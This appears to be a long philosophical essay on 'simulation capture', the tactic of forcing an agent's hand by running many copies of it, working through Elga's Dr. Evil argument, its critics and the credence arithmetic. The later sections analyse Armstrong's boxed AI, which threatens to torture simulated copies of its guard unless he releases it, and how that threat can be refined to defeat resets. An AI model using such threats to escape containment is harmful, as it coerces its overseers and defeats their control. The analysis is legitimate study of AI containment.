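# Simulating copies of an AI's situation to control its decisions

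## What the attack is and the arithmetic behind it

Simulation capture is a hypothetical way to control an agent by making it think it is probably a computer simulation. An attacker runs many simulations of the agent in exactly its present situation, or convinces the agent that they are running. Each simulation has the agent's memories and observes what the agent observes, so the agent cannot tell whether it is the original. The attacker then makes a demand, and has complete power over any simulation that refuses. An agent that may well be a simulation therefore has a reason to obey. So does the original, because it has the same evidence and reasons from it in the same way.

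The name comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who gave it in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) to a thought experiment of Stuart Armstrong's, in which an AI shut in a box tells its human guard that it has already copied him. The philosopher Adam Elga had already worked out a version without an AI in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In some later versions there are no humans, and superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) simulate one another or one another's AIs. This kind of conflict is called simulation warfare.

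The same mechanism might work in humanity's favor. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for an AI that behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward it. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that a future humanity run such simulations as protection against a rogue AI, meaning a powerful AI that is outside human control and pursues goals harmful to humanity.

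Nobody can simulate a human being in anything like this detail today. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, lists manipulation and threats among the uses of simulations that could lead to catastrophe. Saad estimates a probability of about 60% that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. An AI is an easier target than a person because it is already a program. Anyone who obtains it can run as many copies as their computers can hold, though they still have to fake its surroundings convincingly.

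### The steps of the attack

Some terms first. Base reality is the physical world in which the simulations run, and which is not itself a simulation. The target is the agent, human or AI, whose decision the attacker wants to control. A simulated copy is a running simulation of the target that has the same memories and observations as the target. The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker builds a model of the target and its surroundings, accurate enough that a simulated copy will not notice any difference.
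2. The attacker runs N simulated copies up to the moment of decision, each observing exactly what the target observes.
3. The attacker states a demand, which the target and all N copies receive in the same words.
4. The attacker watches what each copy does, and rewards the copies that comply or punishes the ones that refuse.

None of these steps does anything to the target itself, which may be entirely out of the attacker's reach. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force cannot get at him. It builds a duplicate of him instead, in a replica of the battlestation, and arranges for both men to read the same letter. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. He may not care in the least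 what happens to duplicates, but that does not help him much, because the man reading the letter cannot be sure that he is not the duplicate. (This duplicate is a physical one. The reasoning would be the same for a simulated copy, so long as simulations can have experiences.)

Some versions of the attack work without the letter. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that never contacts its target, a newly built AI. The target thinks about what a distant superintelligence would want, concludes that the superintelligence is probably running many AIs like itself, and revises its view of where it is. The copies need not be exact, so long as the target cannot tell itself apart from them by introspection. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence would obviously prefer to have the target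 expect the copies without using any resources to run them. The target's decision therefore depends on its own estimate of whether the copies exist, and the arithmetic has to allow for the possibility that they do not.

### From copies to credence

In the simpler case, the target is certain that the copies exist. It knows that one individual is in base reality and N more are in the attacker's computers, all with the same experiences, but it does not know which of them it is. An agent's self-locating credence is the probability it gives to being one particular individual among several it cannot tell apart.

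Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, explains the usual way of setting such a credence by a comparison with smoking. If one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, then a person who knows nothing about herself except that she smokes should put her own chance at one in fifteen. Likewise, a target that knows only that it is one of N + 1 individuals, N of them simulated, should put its credence in being simulated at

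N/(N + 1).

Under Elga's indifference principle, an agent should give equal credence to being each of the individuals in its world whose experiences match its own. This leads to the same fraction. Dr. Evil, who has one duplicate, should give a credence of one half to being the duplicate. With a million copies, the credence in being a copy rises to 99.9999%.

The same counting underlies a better-known argument about whether we are all living in a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things must be true. Either almost no civilizations at our level reach the point where they could run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of those that reach it want to, or almost all people with experiences like ours are in simulations. He reasoned that computing power would be so plentiful that simulated people would vastly outnumber the rest if even a modest share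 of civilizations ran such simulations. He estimated that a single planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity. Bostrom did not conclude that we are simulated, and Thomas reads him as giving the third possibility a credence of roughly one third. Simulation capture involves a narrower question, because a particular attacker has a motive to copy a particular target and usually sends a message announcing the copies.

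The target may doubt that the copies exist, since the attacker could be bluffing or lack the computers to run them. A human target can also doubt that simulations have experiences, and if they have none, anyone who is conscious is not a simulation. Let q be the probability the target would assign, before asking which individual it is, to the attacker really running N copies with experiences like the target's. There are two ways to combine q with N, and they can give very different answers.

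One is to let each possible world keep its prior weight. The world with copies in it has weight q, and there the target's credence in being simulated is N/(N + 1). The world without copies has weight 1 − q, and there the target is certainly real. Writing s for the overall credence in being simulated, this gives

s = qN/(N + 1).

However many copies the attacker claims to have made, s cannot exceed q. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, makes this point against the popular claim, made by Elon Musk, that the odds against our living in base reality are a billion to one. Kipping thinks people get such figures by counting simulated worlds and forgetting the possibility that nobody ever makes any. Starting from even odds on whether anyone does, Kipping finds that the credence in being simulated stays below 50% and approaches it only as the number of simulations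 goes to infinity.

The other way is to let worlds gain weight with the number of observers like oneself. Saad notes that some principles of self-locating belief favor hypotheses with abundant observers, and this is how that works in the present case. The world with copies contains N + 1 individuals with the target's experiences, so its weight becomes q(N + 1). The world without them contains one, so its weight remains 1 − q. The two add up to qN + 1, and the simulated copies account for qN of the total:

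s = qN/(qN + 1).

For any fixed q above zero, the attacker can bring s as close to 1 as they like by making enough copies.

If a target thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attacker has really run a million copies, then q = 0.001 and N = 1,000,000. Its credence in being simulated is about 0.1% by the first formula and 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, by the second.

The two formulas disagree about the probability that a million copies exist if the target is real. Thomas proves that, under the usual rule for self-locating credence, the odds of being simulated are at least as great as the expected ratio of simulated to real people, calculated on the assumption that one is real. (The assumption is needed because what one knows about computers is knowledge about base reality only if one lives there.) If the probability of a million copies is still one in a thousand on that assumption,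 the expected ratio is 1,000 to 1, and the second formula's credence follows. The first formula requires the probability to fall to about one in a billion, which makes learning that one is real overwhelming evidence that the attacker was bluffing.

That seems odd, since the attacker's computers and motives haven't changed. But the second formula has a strange consequence too. The target begins 99.9% sure that there are no copies and ends up 99.9% sure that there are, because there would be so many of them if there were any. Claiming a larger N would apparently help the attacker even more if q stayed fixed, but a sensible target will lower q as the claimed N rises, because a billion copies are harder to believe in than ten. If q falls at least as fast as 1/N, the attacker gains nothing by claiming more copies. Whether q should fall that fast depends on what the target knows about the attacker's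 resources, and I see no general rule for it in the arithmetic.

The indifference principle does not settle the dispute, because Elga restricts it to individuals within a single possible world, and the dispute is over how to weigh worlds with copies against worlds without them. If the attacker can prove that the copies exist, the dispute disappears, because both formulas reduce to N/(N + 1) when q is 1.

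### How large the threat must be

A high credence in being simulated is not enough to make the target obey. That also depends on what is at stake. Let T be the punishment that a simulated refuser suffers, and C the cost of yielding in base reality, both measured by how much the target minds them. Assume that the target cares only about what happens to itself, that a copy which yields loses nothing, and that the attacker cannot touch a real target who refuses. Refusing then has an expected cost of sT, and yielding has an expected cost of (1 − s)C. The target does better to yield when

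sT > (1 − s)C.

T divided by C has to be greater than the odds that the target is real. For Dr. Evil those odds are even, so he should surrender if he minds torture more than giving up his plans, as Elga supposes he does.

For the target with q = 0.001 and N = 1,000,000, the size of the threat needed depends on the formula. The first formula gives the target a 0.1% credence in being simulated, so T must exceed about 1,000 times C. The second gives it a credence of 99.9%, so T need only exceed a thousandth of C. If yielding would be as bad for the target as a day in prison, the attacker has to threaten each copy with nearly three years in prison under the first formula and a minute and a half under the second.

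Holding q at 0.001 and varying the number of copies gives the following.

| Copies (N) | Credence if worlds keep their prior weight | T must exceed | Credence if worlds gain weight with observers | T must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1,999 C | 0.1% | 1,000 C |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 C | 50% | C |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 999 C | 99.9% | 0.001 C |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 999 C | 99.9999% | 0.000001 C |

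If worlds keep their prior weight, a single copy gets the attacker halfway to the ceiling, and nearly all the effort spent on further copies is wasted. The attacker would do better to make the threat more believable or more severe. If a world's weight grows with its number of observers, more copies can make up for a mild or doubtful threat, provided that q stays the same, so they may well be worth making. Yudkowsky's superintelligence could gain control of everything the target would otherwise control, possibly a large region of space, by using a much smaller amount of resources on computing.

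The same inequality covers rewards, with the reward for a simulated copy that complies in place of T. In Matolcsi's proposal, a rogue AI that spares humanity gives up one planet if it is in base reality and receives ten if it is in a simulation. For an AI that values every planet equally, sparing humanity is the better bet when 10s > 1 − s, or when its credence in being simulated is above one in eleven, about 9%. The proposal puts the ten planets in base reality, which is necessary because an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible would have no use for simulated planets.

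The result depends heavily on the assumption that the target is self-interested. A guard who cares about other people must include in C the harm a rogue AI would do to them if he let it out, and no threat to him alone may be large enough to outweigh that. A target that cares about its copies for their own sake, however, has some reason to yield even if it is certain that it is real.

Elga concludes that the target should yield, although he admits that he is not entirely comfortable with this. Others reply that the target should not believe it is simulated. Weatherson argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that the indifference principle cannot support that belief. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smart AI could work out with great confidence that it had left any synthetic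 environment. The remaining position is that the target may believe it is probably a copy and still refuse, for example because it follows an updateless policy, which is a rule it adopts for all the situations it might face and keeps even after learning which one it is in.

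## Should a copied agent think it is probably the copy?

Elga's paper is mostly about what Dr. Evil should believe, and the advice to surrender follows from that. Elga thinks that reading the letter should leave Dr. Evil evenly split about whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, so it would be a mistake to decide in advance to ignore any such letter. Dr. Evil might defend that decision by saying that he is sure who he is and sure that nobody can get into his battlestation. He might add that if the Philosophy Defense Force builds a duplicate of him, the duplicate will be just as sure that he is Dr. Evil, and will be wrong.

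A natural objection is that Dr. Evil remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier awakening, but he shouldn't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Memory is usually good evidence, but not for deciding between two possibilities when you know your memories would be the same in both. Dr. Evil can likewise trust that his memories record what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that any of it happened to him. Elga compares him to a person who has received transplanted memories of holding a one-eyed teddy bear, and who can be confident that somebody once held the bear and equally confident that it was somebody else.

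This makes it plausible that Dr. Evil should be unsure whether he is the original or the copy. Elga needs a longer argument to show that he should consider the two equally likely.

### Three cases and a coin

In Duplication, researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps and put the duplicate in an identical room. The next morning, the two men wake in states that they could not tell apart. Al knows the plan in advance, as he does in all three cases. Let p be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al. Elga wants to show that p is one half.

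In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while Al sleeps. They duplicate him whichever way it lands, so p should be the same as before.

In Coma, the researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al, but let only one man wake, while the other goes into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails.

Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes in Toss and Duplication:

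1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he then learns that he is Al.
3. It should also be 10% if he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Elga regards only the last of these as controversial, and he uses Coma to defend it. A man who wakes in Coma knows exactly this either-or fact. He also knew the night before that somebody would wake feeling just as he does now, whichever way the coin fell, so Elga concludes that waking gives him no evidence about the coin. If the man trusted his memories of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads, even if he were the duplicate and it had landed tails. Al could therefore foresee that whoever woke up would feel sure of something that had only a 10% chance of happening.

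The rest is algebra. By the first two claims, the coin and Al's identity are independent, so his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1p, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − p). The third claim then requires that

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is p = 1/2. The credences come out like this:

| Case | Heads, Al | Heads, duplicate | Tails, Al | Tails, duplicate | Credence in being Al |
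|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | no coin | no coin | no coin | no coin | 50% |
| Toss and Duplication | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Coma | 10% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

An appendix extends the argument to people who are also unsure about many other things, by looking at their credences given that they are one of two particular individuals.

### Why only within one world

Elga limits the principle to predicaments within a single possible world because he thinks the unrestricted version is absurd. If all indistinguishable predicaments deserved equal credence, you would have to think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you exactly your current experiences, as that you live in the world you think you do. But some possible worlds are much more plausible than others, and a person can reasonably give very little credence to a far-fetched one even if they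 can't rule it out.

Elga therefore separates two kinds of doubt. Ordinary scepticism is doubt about what the world is like. If nothing existed except one deluded brain, for example, most of what you believe would be false. Elga thinks we may have a default bias against hypotheses like that. Self-locating doubt is compatible with everything you believe about what the world contains. After reading the letter, Dr. Evil believes that there is a battlestation on the moon and a replica of it in a laboratory, and he only wonders which one he is in. Under the indifference principle, he is not entitled to a default bias against being in the laboratory. Elga borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled MAINTENANCE MAN DUSTS BRAINS IN VATS. If there are enough of those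 brains, the man should be confident that he is one of them.

An attacker who uses simulation capture is trying to move the target from ordinary scepticism to the maintenance man's position. Most people can dismiss the idea that life might be a simulation, but it is harder to dismiss good evidence that a million simulations of this very conversation are running.

In *Indifference*, a blog post about Elga's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the restriction arbitrary, because whether two individuals share a world should matter no more than whether they share a city. He adds that the restriction does not really keep scepticism out, since a sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building vats. Schwarz would let Dr. Evil's credence depend on his beliefs before the letter as well as on his evidence, and concludes that Dr. Evil should be unimpressed.

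The restriction does have a rationale. Some hypotheses about what the world is like are simpler or better supported than others. But once it is settled that both men exist, "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am the duplicate" describe the same world, so neither is a simpler account of it. Schwarz's own rule also has the drawback that the duplicate, who remembers the same earlier beliefs, will be just as unimpressed by the threat, and the Force will torture him.

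Elga is himself uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each set to be tortured if it ever surrendered. On reading the letter, he would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions. One might object that if Dr. Evil trusts his memory of building the brains, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replies, as with the teddy bear, that he should trust the memory only about what Dr. Evil did.

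*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports Elga's application of the principle to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot tell the awakenings apart. But the paper also describes as "somewhat unsettling" the principle's preference for situations with many duplicates of ourselves.

### Risk, uncertainty and infinitely many Morgans

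Weatherson accepts much of the argument but not the 10% in Coma. He mainly objects that indifference principles treat uncertainty as risk, a distinction he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player facing a fair wheel has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same chance, but nobody has comparable grounds for putting a precise probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson holds that we are uncertain by default and need some knowledge to reach a definite probability, knowledge that Al lacks about whether he is the duplicate.

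Weatherson would therefore give Al a range of credences instead of exactly 50%. Al might have a credence of anywhere from 20% to 80% in being Al, and the same range for being the duplicate, which still treats the two men alike. When he wakes in Coma, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and Weatherson thinks the coin then becomes as uncertain as his identity. With this range, his credence in heads would spread from exactly 10% to between about 3% and 31%. He has no reason to raise or lower it, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10%.

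Weatherson's analogy is a horse race with six runners. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows he does this but knows nothing about the horses. Then she hears a party next door and realizes that Mack has won, so the die must have landed on the winning horse's number. Weatherson thinks Jane should now be as uncertain about the die as she was about the race.

The best reply is that knowledge should reduce ignorance here. Suppose there are only two horses, and Mack chooses by tossing a coin that picks horse 1 in 99 tosses out of 100. If Jane's credence that horse 1 will win ranges from 10% to 90%, hearing that Mack has won should move it to a range of about 92% to 99.9%. Knowing about the coin has removed most of her uncertainty about the race. But if her range starts at 0 to 100%, it stays there however biased the coin is, and it is hard to accept that she can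 never learn anything from Mack's winning. A moderately wide range seems defensible to me, but the widest one does not. With a moderately wide range, Dr. Evil still has to take seriously that he may be the duplicate.

Weatherson also argues that giving equal credence to being each duplicate can be incoherent. Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number on each one's left leg in ink she can't see. If she gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero. But then the credences add up to zero, although she is certain that she has some number. This breaks countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities, even in an endless list, must add up to the probability that one of them is true.

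The problem gets worse when Dr. Evil adds that he has made Morgan immortal, that he wipes her memory every fifty years, and that the number on her right leg is the number of wipes so far. She wonders whether the left number is at least as large as the right, and her answer depends on which leg she thinks about first. If the left number is 57, only 58 values of the right number (0 to 57) are small enough and infinitely many are too large, so the probability is zero. The same holds for any other left number. But if she starts with the right number and it is 68, only 68 values of the left number are too small and infinitely many are large enough, so the probability is one.

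Weatherson argues against accepting the indifference principle only for finite numbers of copies, a restriction that might seem reasonable because no attacker has infinitely many computers. In his example, Dr. Evil will roll a die and torture another victim, Odysseus, if it lands on 6. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was on entering the room, and roll again for both of them. If they escape, he will make two duplicates of each, and so on until he rolls a 6 and tortures the latest group. (If a 6 never comes up, he will bring everyone back and torture them all.) Based on the die, Odysseus's chance of torture is one in six. But if there is only one Odysseus in the end, Dr. Evil tortures him. If there are three, he tortures two of them, and if there are seven, he tortures four. More than half are tortured in every case, so by the indifference principle the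 chance seems to be above one half. This conflict arises because infinitely many duplicates are possible, even though that outcome has probability zero.

The conflict depends on there being no last round. If Dr. Evil has to stop after, say, twenty rolls, he must either release or torture everyone who is left. If he releases them, there is an outcome in which nobody is tortured, so it is false that more than half always are. If he tortures them, the chance of torture is no longer one in six. A target facing finite computers can therefore use the principle without this conflict. Someone who wants rules of reasoning to work in every conceivable case will still count the infinite cases against the principle. Weatherson does, although he concedes that they aren't a knockdown argument.

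### The Monty Hall charge

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga's reasoning makes the same mistake many people make in the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with no car behind it. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Door 2 now has a two-thirds chance of having the car, because the host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. Many people think doors 1 and 2 are equally likely because they take into account that the car isn't behind door 3, but not how they learned this.

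The parallel shows in how Al learns the either-or fact. In Coma, someone was bound to wake up and learn it, however the coin landed. In Toss and Duplication, both men wake up, and it is true of only one of them. Al might have been the other one, in which case he would have learned the opposite. So once Al learns the either-or fact, his credence in heads could be 10% in Coma and something else in Toss and Duplication, and Elga would then not be justified in applying the figure from one case to the other. If Al began Toss and Duplication 90% confident that he was Al, learning the either-or fact should raise his credence in heads to 50%.

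In a footnote, Elga imagines a version of Coma in which both men wake and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. Anyone still awake after that has learned the either-or fact from exactly the starting point of Toss and Duplication. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds and finally to nothing, which is the original Coma case, and he thinks the right credence in heads stays the same throughout. A critic who accepts 10% only for Coma has to hold that even a one-second delay changes the answer. That is odd but perhaps not absurd, because with any delay two men are awake and either might be put into a coma, whereas with no delay only one man is awake.

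Marcoci (2017), in *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality*, claims more broadly that all existing justifications of the restricted indifference principle contain the same mistake. Even if this is right, it only removes reasons for Dr. Evil to assign a probability of one half to being the copy, without giving him any reason to be certain that he is on the moon.

### The circularity charge

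Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the step from Coma to Toss and Duplication, as Weatherson does, but object that the 10% in Coma already assumes what Elga wants to prove. Elga holds that Al has neither gained nor lost information about the coin. They reply that he has done both, because he no longer knows that he is Al and has learned that who he is depends on how the coin landed.

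The effect of this on the coin depends on p. By Bayes' theorem, Al's credence in heads when he wakes in Coma should be 10% multiplied by

F = p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

If p is 0.9, then F is 5, and his credence in heads rises to 50%. F equals 1, leaving the credence at 10%, only if p is 0.5. Azhar and colleagues then run Elga's argument with F included and find that the final value of p always equals the initial one. Al can therefore start out 90% confident that he is Al and stay that way without contradicting himself.

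Elga told them by email that he could avoid circular reasoning by treating the third claim as an undefended premise, provided that it is credible without already accepting indifference. They agree that this would avoid the circularity, but they don't find the premise credible on its own and see no reason why intelligent people should agree about it.

I think the principle has some independent appeal. If Al is 90% confident of being himself, he can foresee the night before that whoever wakes in Coma will think the coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, even though it had a 10% chance of landing heads. That looks wrong even to someone with no view about duplicates. But this appeal rests on an intuition, and Elga claims to have proved the principle.

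Azhar and colleagues accept the principle anyway. They think equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favor either identity, and they plan to use it to assess cosmological theories. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, assuming he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

A more radical view is that there is no correct credence. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, contrasts Dr. Evil with someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. A biological process determined when the sleeper woke, so the sleeper's credences can reflect how that process works. No process places a person in either Dr. Evil or his duplicate. Both men exist, and there are no further physical facts for a credence to reflect. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) makes a similar point about Freya, who goes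 through a duplicating machine, after which one copy sees a green room and the other a blue one. Outside observers could repeat the experiment many times without getting statistics on which color Freya "actually saw", so any probability she gives to seeing green is an addition to the physics.

Adlam concludes that any consistent assignment of probabilities is permissible. One argument against this is that if people bet according to the indifference principle, most of them will win. Adlam replies that such arguments only reflect the bettor's practical goals. Someone who wants as many of the copies as possible to be right has a reason to bet that way, but someone with other aims may not. If Adlam is right, Dr. Evil can rationally stay certain that he is Dr. Evil, though he could just as rationally be certain that he is the duplicate.

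### How much the attack needs

The attack can work even if Dr. Evil's credence in being the duplicate is below one half. By the inequality for yielding, 10% is enough if torture is more than nine times as bad for him as surrendering.

He still has reason to surrender if his credence that he is the duplicate is a range rather than a single number. If the range runs from 20% to 80%, surrender is the better choice at every point in it as long as torture is more than four times as bad as surrendering. If it runs from 0 to 100%, comparing expected harms doesn't settle the choice, and he needs another rule. One cautious rule is to make the worst possible outcome as mild as he can. Under that rule he should surrender whenever torture is worse than surrendering, which is the same threshold as under exact indifference with one duplicate. Running more copies would then give him no more reason to surrender.

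The principle matters more when the attacker relies on running many copies. Elga mentions an intermediate view, credited to the philosopher James Pryor, that knowing about the duplication only partly undermines Al's memories of being Al. Suppose Dr. Evil's memories make him ten times as likely to be the original as to be any given copy. With one copy, his credence in being a copy is 1/11, or about 9%. With a thousand copies, it is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. To overcome a fixed bias of this kind, the attacker only has to run more copies, which may take little compute.

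The target can resist large numbers of copies only if its confidence in being the original does not fall toward zero as the copies multiply. If Dr. Evil stays 90% confident that he is the original however many copies there are, and divides the other 10% among them, adding more copies won't sway him, although a severe enough threat still will. Some theories of evidence would let him ignore even that threat. Weatherson discusses Timothy Williamson's view that what a person knows is part of their evidence, so two people who feel exactly alike can have different evidence. If the real Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, his evidence rules out his being in the laboratory. A duplicate who accepts the same theory will be just as confident that he is on the moon, and will suffer as a result, but the real Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to his duplicates.

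The attacker only needs to know what the target will actually believe. Dr. Evil may have read all the objections and decided that nothing obliges him to think he is the duplicate. But if, with ten minutes to decide, he still thinks there is a one-third chance that he is, surrendering is the better choice by his own standards, provided he minds torture more than twice as much as giving up his plans.

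## The boxed AI that says it has copied its guard

Stuart Armstrong's short post *The AI in a box boxes you*, from February 2010, poses a problem similar to Dr. Evil's. The world is better off if Dr. Evil, a villain, surrenders, but surrender in Armstrong's case might be a disaster. Dave is guarding a superintelligent AI in a "box", meaning it can communicate with the world only through a text terminal. He can release it by pressing a button. He has talked to it twice, for three seconds about the weather and then for twenty seconds, and is about to leave when it makes one last attempt to persuade him to release it.

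The AI says that if Dave doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for what the copy experiences as a thousand years. It adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and experience everything he has experienced since, and that it will torture only the copies that decide not to release it. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

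### Two different threats

The AI's first threat is an ordinary hostage threat. Dave knows who he is, and the victims would be other people. He can ignore the threat if he doesn't care about simulated people. If he cares about them as much as anyone else, he faces a hard choice between three billion years of torture (three million copies for a thousand years each) and whatever the AI would do to the world if released.

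One reader of the post replied that the copies should get a vote. They have Dave's values, so if he would accept torture to keep a dangerous AI locked up, they would too, and it would be odd to release the AI for the sake of people who would all ask him not to. This is a reasonable point about what the copies would want before the torture began, but a copy five hundred years into it may have changed his mind.

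The second threat works even on a guard who cares only about himself, because he may be one of the copies. The AI waits for each copy to decide before hurting him because it needs the real Dave to be unsure who he is. If it tortured the copies straight away, the real Dave would notice that nothing hurt and know that he was real. For the same reason, the AI should turn down a guard who offers to release it if it can torture him for one minute right now. Copies can't release the AI, so it gains nothing by forcing them to press the button. This answers the commenters who argued that if the AI really had Dave in its power, it would torture him until he pressed the button, so a Dave who feels fine must be real.

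Armstrong's AI speaks of what it *will* do, and one commenter concluded that no copies could exist yet, since the AI was still waiting for an answer. But Dave can't use this to show that he is real, because a copy made next week would hear the same words and could make the same argument.

The wording also causes a problem if the AI makes copies only after the real Dave has refused, because copies then exist only if Dave refuses. A guard who is certain he will press the button can be certain he is real, while a guard who is certain he will refuse should think he is almost certainly a copy. Scott Alexander's retelling in *The Hour I First Believed* avoids this by having the AI say that it made a million copies five minutes ago, and that they and the real guard are all hearing the same message.

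### What each guard stands to lose

The effect of Dave's choice depends on whether he is the real Dave or a copy. As before, C is the loss from yielding in base reality and T is the punishment for a copy that refuses.

| Dave's choice | If he is real | If he is a simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Release the AI | The AI goes free, which costs C | Nothing leaves the box, and the AI doesn't torture him |
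| Refuse | The AI stays in the box, and he goes home | Nothing leaves the box, and the AI tortures him, which costs T |

Suppose Dave is sure the AI has made three million copies of him, and he cares only about himself. The odds are three million to one that he is a copy, so he should release the AI unless its release would be worse for him than three billion years of torture, and being killed by the AI would not be worse than that.

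If Dave cares about other people, the result depends on how he thinks about his choice. Suppose the AI would kill all eight billion people on Earth. If Dave counts only the effects of his own button, which has about a one in three million chance of being connected to anything, pressing it causes about 2,700 expected deaths. He has to weigh these against the thousand years of torture he will almost certainly suffer if he refuses. But all the Daves are identical and in identical situations, so they will all do the same thing. If he thinks of himself as choosing for all of them, releasing the AI kills everyone for certain. He then has to decide whether he is willing to be tortured to save the world, which is how one commenter summed up the whole problem.

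The table assumes that a copy who complies suffers no harm, but the AI has no obvious reason to keep running him. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second one containing a much smaller sum. If the predictor predicts your choice by simulating you, you may be the simulation, in which case you will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing. It is then unclear what you should want, since you won't be around to spend the money. Dave's case is easier, because even a copy who expects to be deleted whatever he does will prefer to avoid a thousand years of torture first.

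An AI could make compliance more attractive. In Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, the AI has created a trillion simulated people, and promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and endless torment to those who don't. In one commenter's version, the AI promises the real guard and his copies a normal human life in pleasant surroundings, though the rest of the universe may be destroyed.

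### Closing the loopholes

Armstrong's post drew nearly four hundred comments. In many of them, readers looked for a loophole in the AI's threat, and other readers then revised the threat to close it.

The first loophole concerns whose choice decides a copy's fate. If the AI tortures all the copies whenever the *real* Dave refuses, a copy's own choice doesn't affect what happens to him. A selfish Dave should then refuse, because refusing avoids C if he is real and loses him nothing if he is a copy. He might still press the button if he thinks of himself as choosing for all the Daves. To put pressure on a selfish guard who considers only the effects of his own choice, the AI has to base each copy's fate on that copy's own choice. Armstrong's wording already suggests this, and the commenters made it explicit.

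Resetting the machine was the most popular reply. If Dave is real, the reset stops the AI. If he is a copy, the real Dave will reset it too, and all the copies will painlessly cease to exist. Whether this works depends on how fast the AI can run the copies. If the real Dave takes ten seconds to reach the switch, the AI has to run millions of copies at once, each about three billion times faster than real time, to fit in a thousand years of torture. One commenter thought that if the AI could do this, Dave would have to let it out, and the mistake had been to leave such a powerful machine with such poor safeguards. If it couldn't, the commenter thought Dave should just switch it off.

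To get around the problem, the AI can simulate the whole conversation, torture the copies that refuse, and only then threaten the real Dave. The real Dave still has a good reason to reset the AI, because that prevents any further torture. But this doesn't reassure a Dave who is wondering whether he is one of the earlier copies, since his reset button would be part of the simulation.

Another reader suggested saving the AI's memory before shutting it down. As computers improved, people could restore the copies and give them enough good years to make up for the bad ones. This might console a copy if the AI had kept his data.

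In a third variant, the guard can't switch the machine off. The AI tells him that he is either real or one of a hundred perfect simulations. Any simulated guard who hasn't pressed the release button within a minute will suffer eternal pain, and nobody outside will intervene. The AI can be confident about what the real guard will do because it has seen what its copies of him do. To make the setting more plausible, one commenter suggested imagining the guard as a junior member of a powerful organization that is determined to keep the boxed AI running and doesn't care about him or his copies.

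In this variant, Dave has only the choice in the table. With a hundred copies, he should be about 99% confident that he is simulated, and if the pain is eternal, even a much lower probability might be enough to sway him. The commenter who devised the variant thought the answer depended on whether Dave cares more about base reality or the world he is in.

### Replies that survive the revisions

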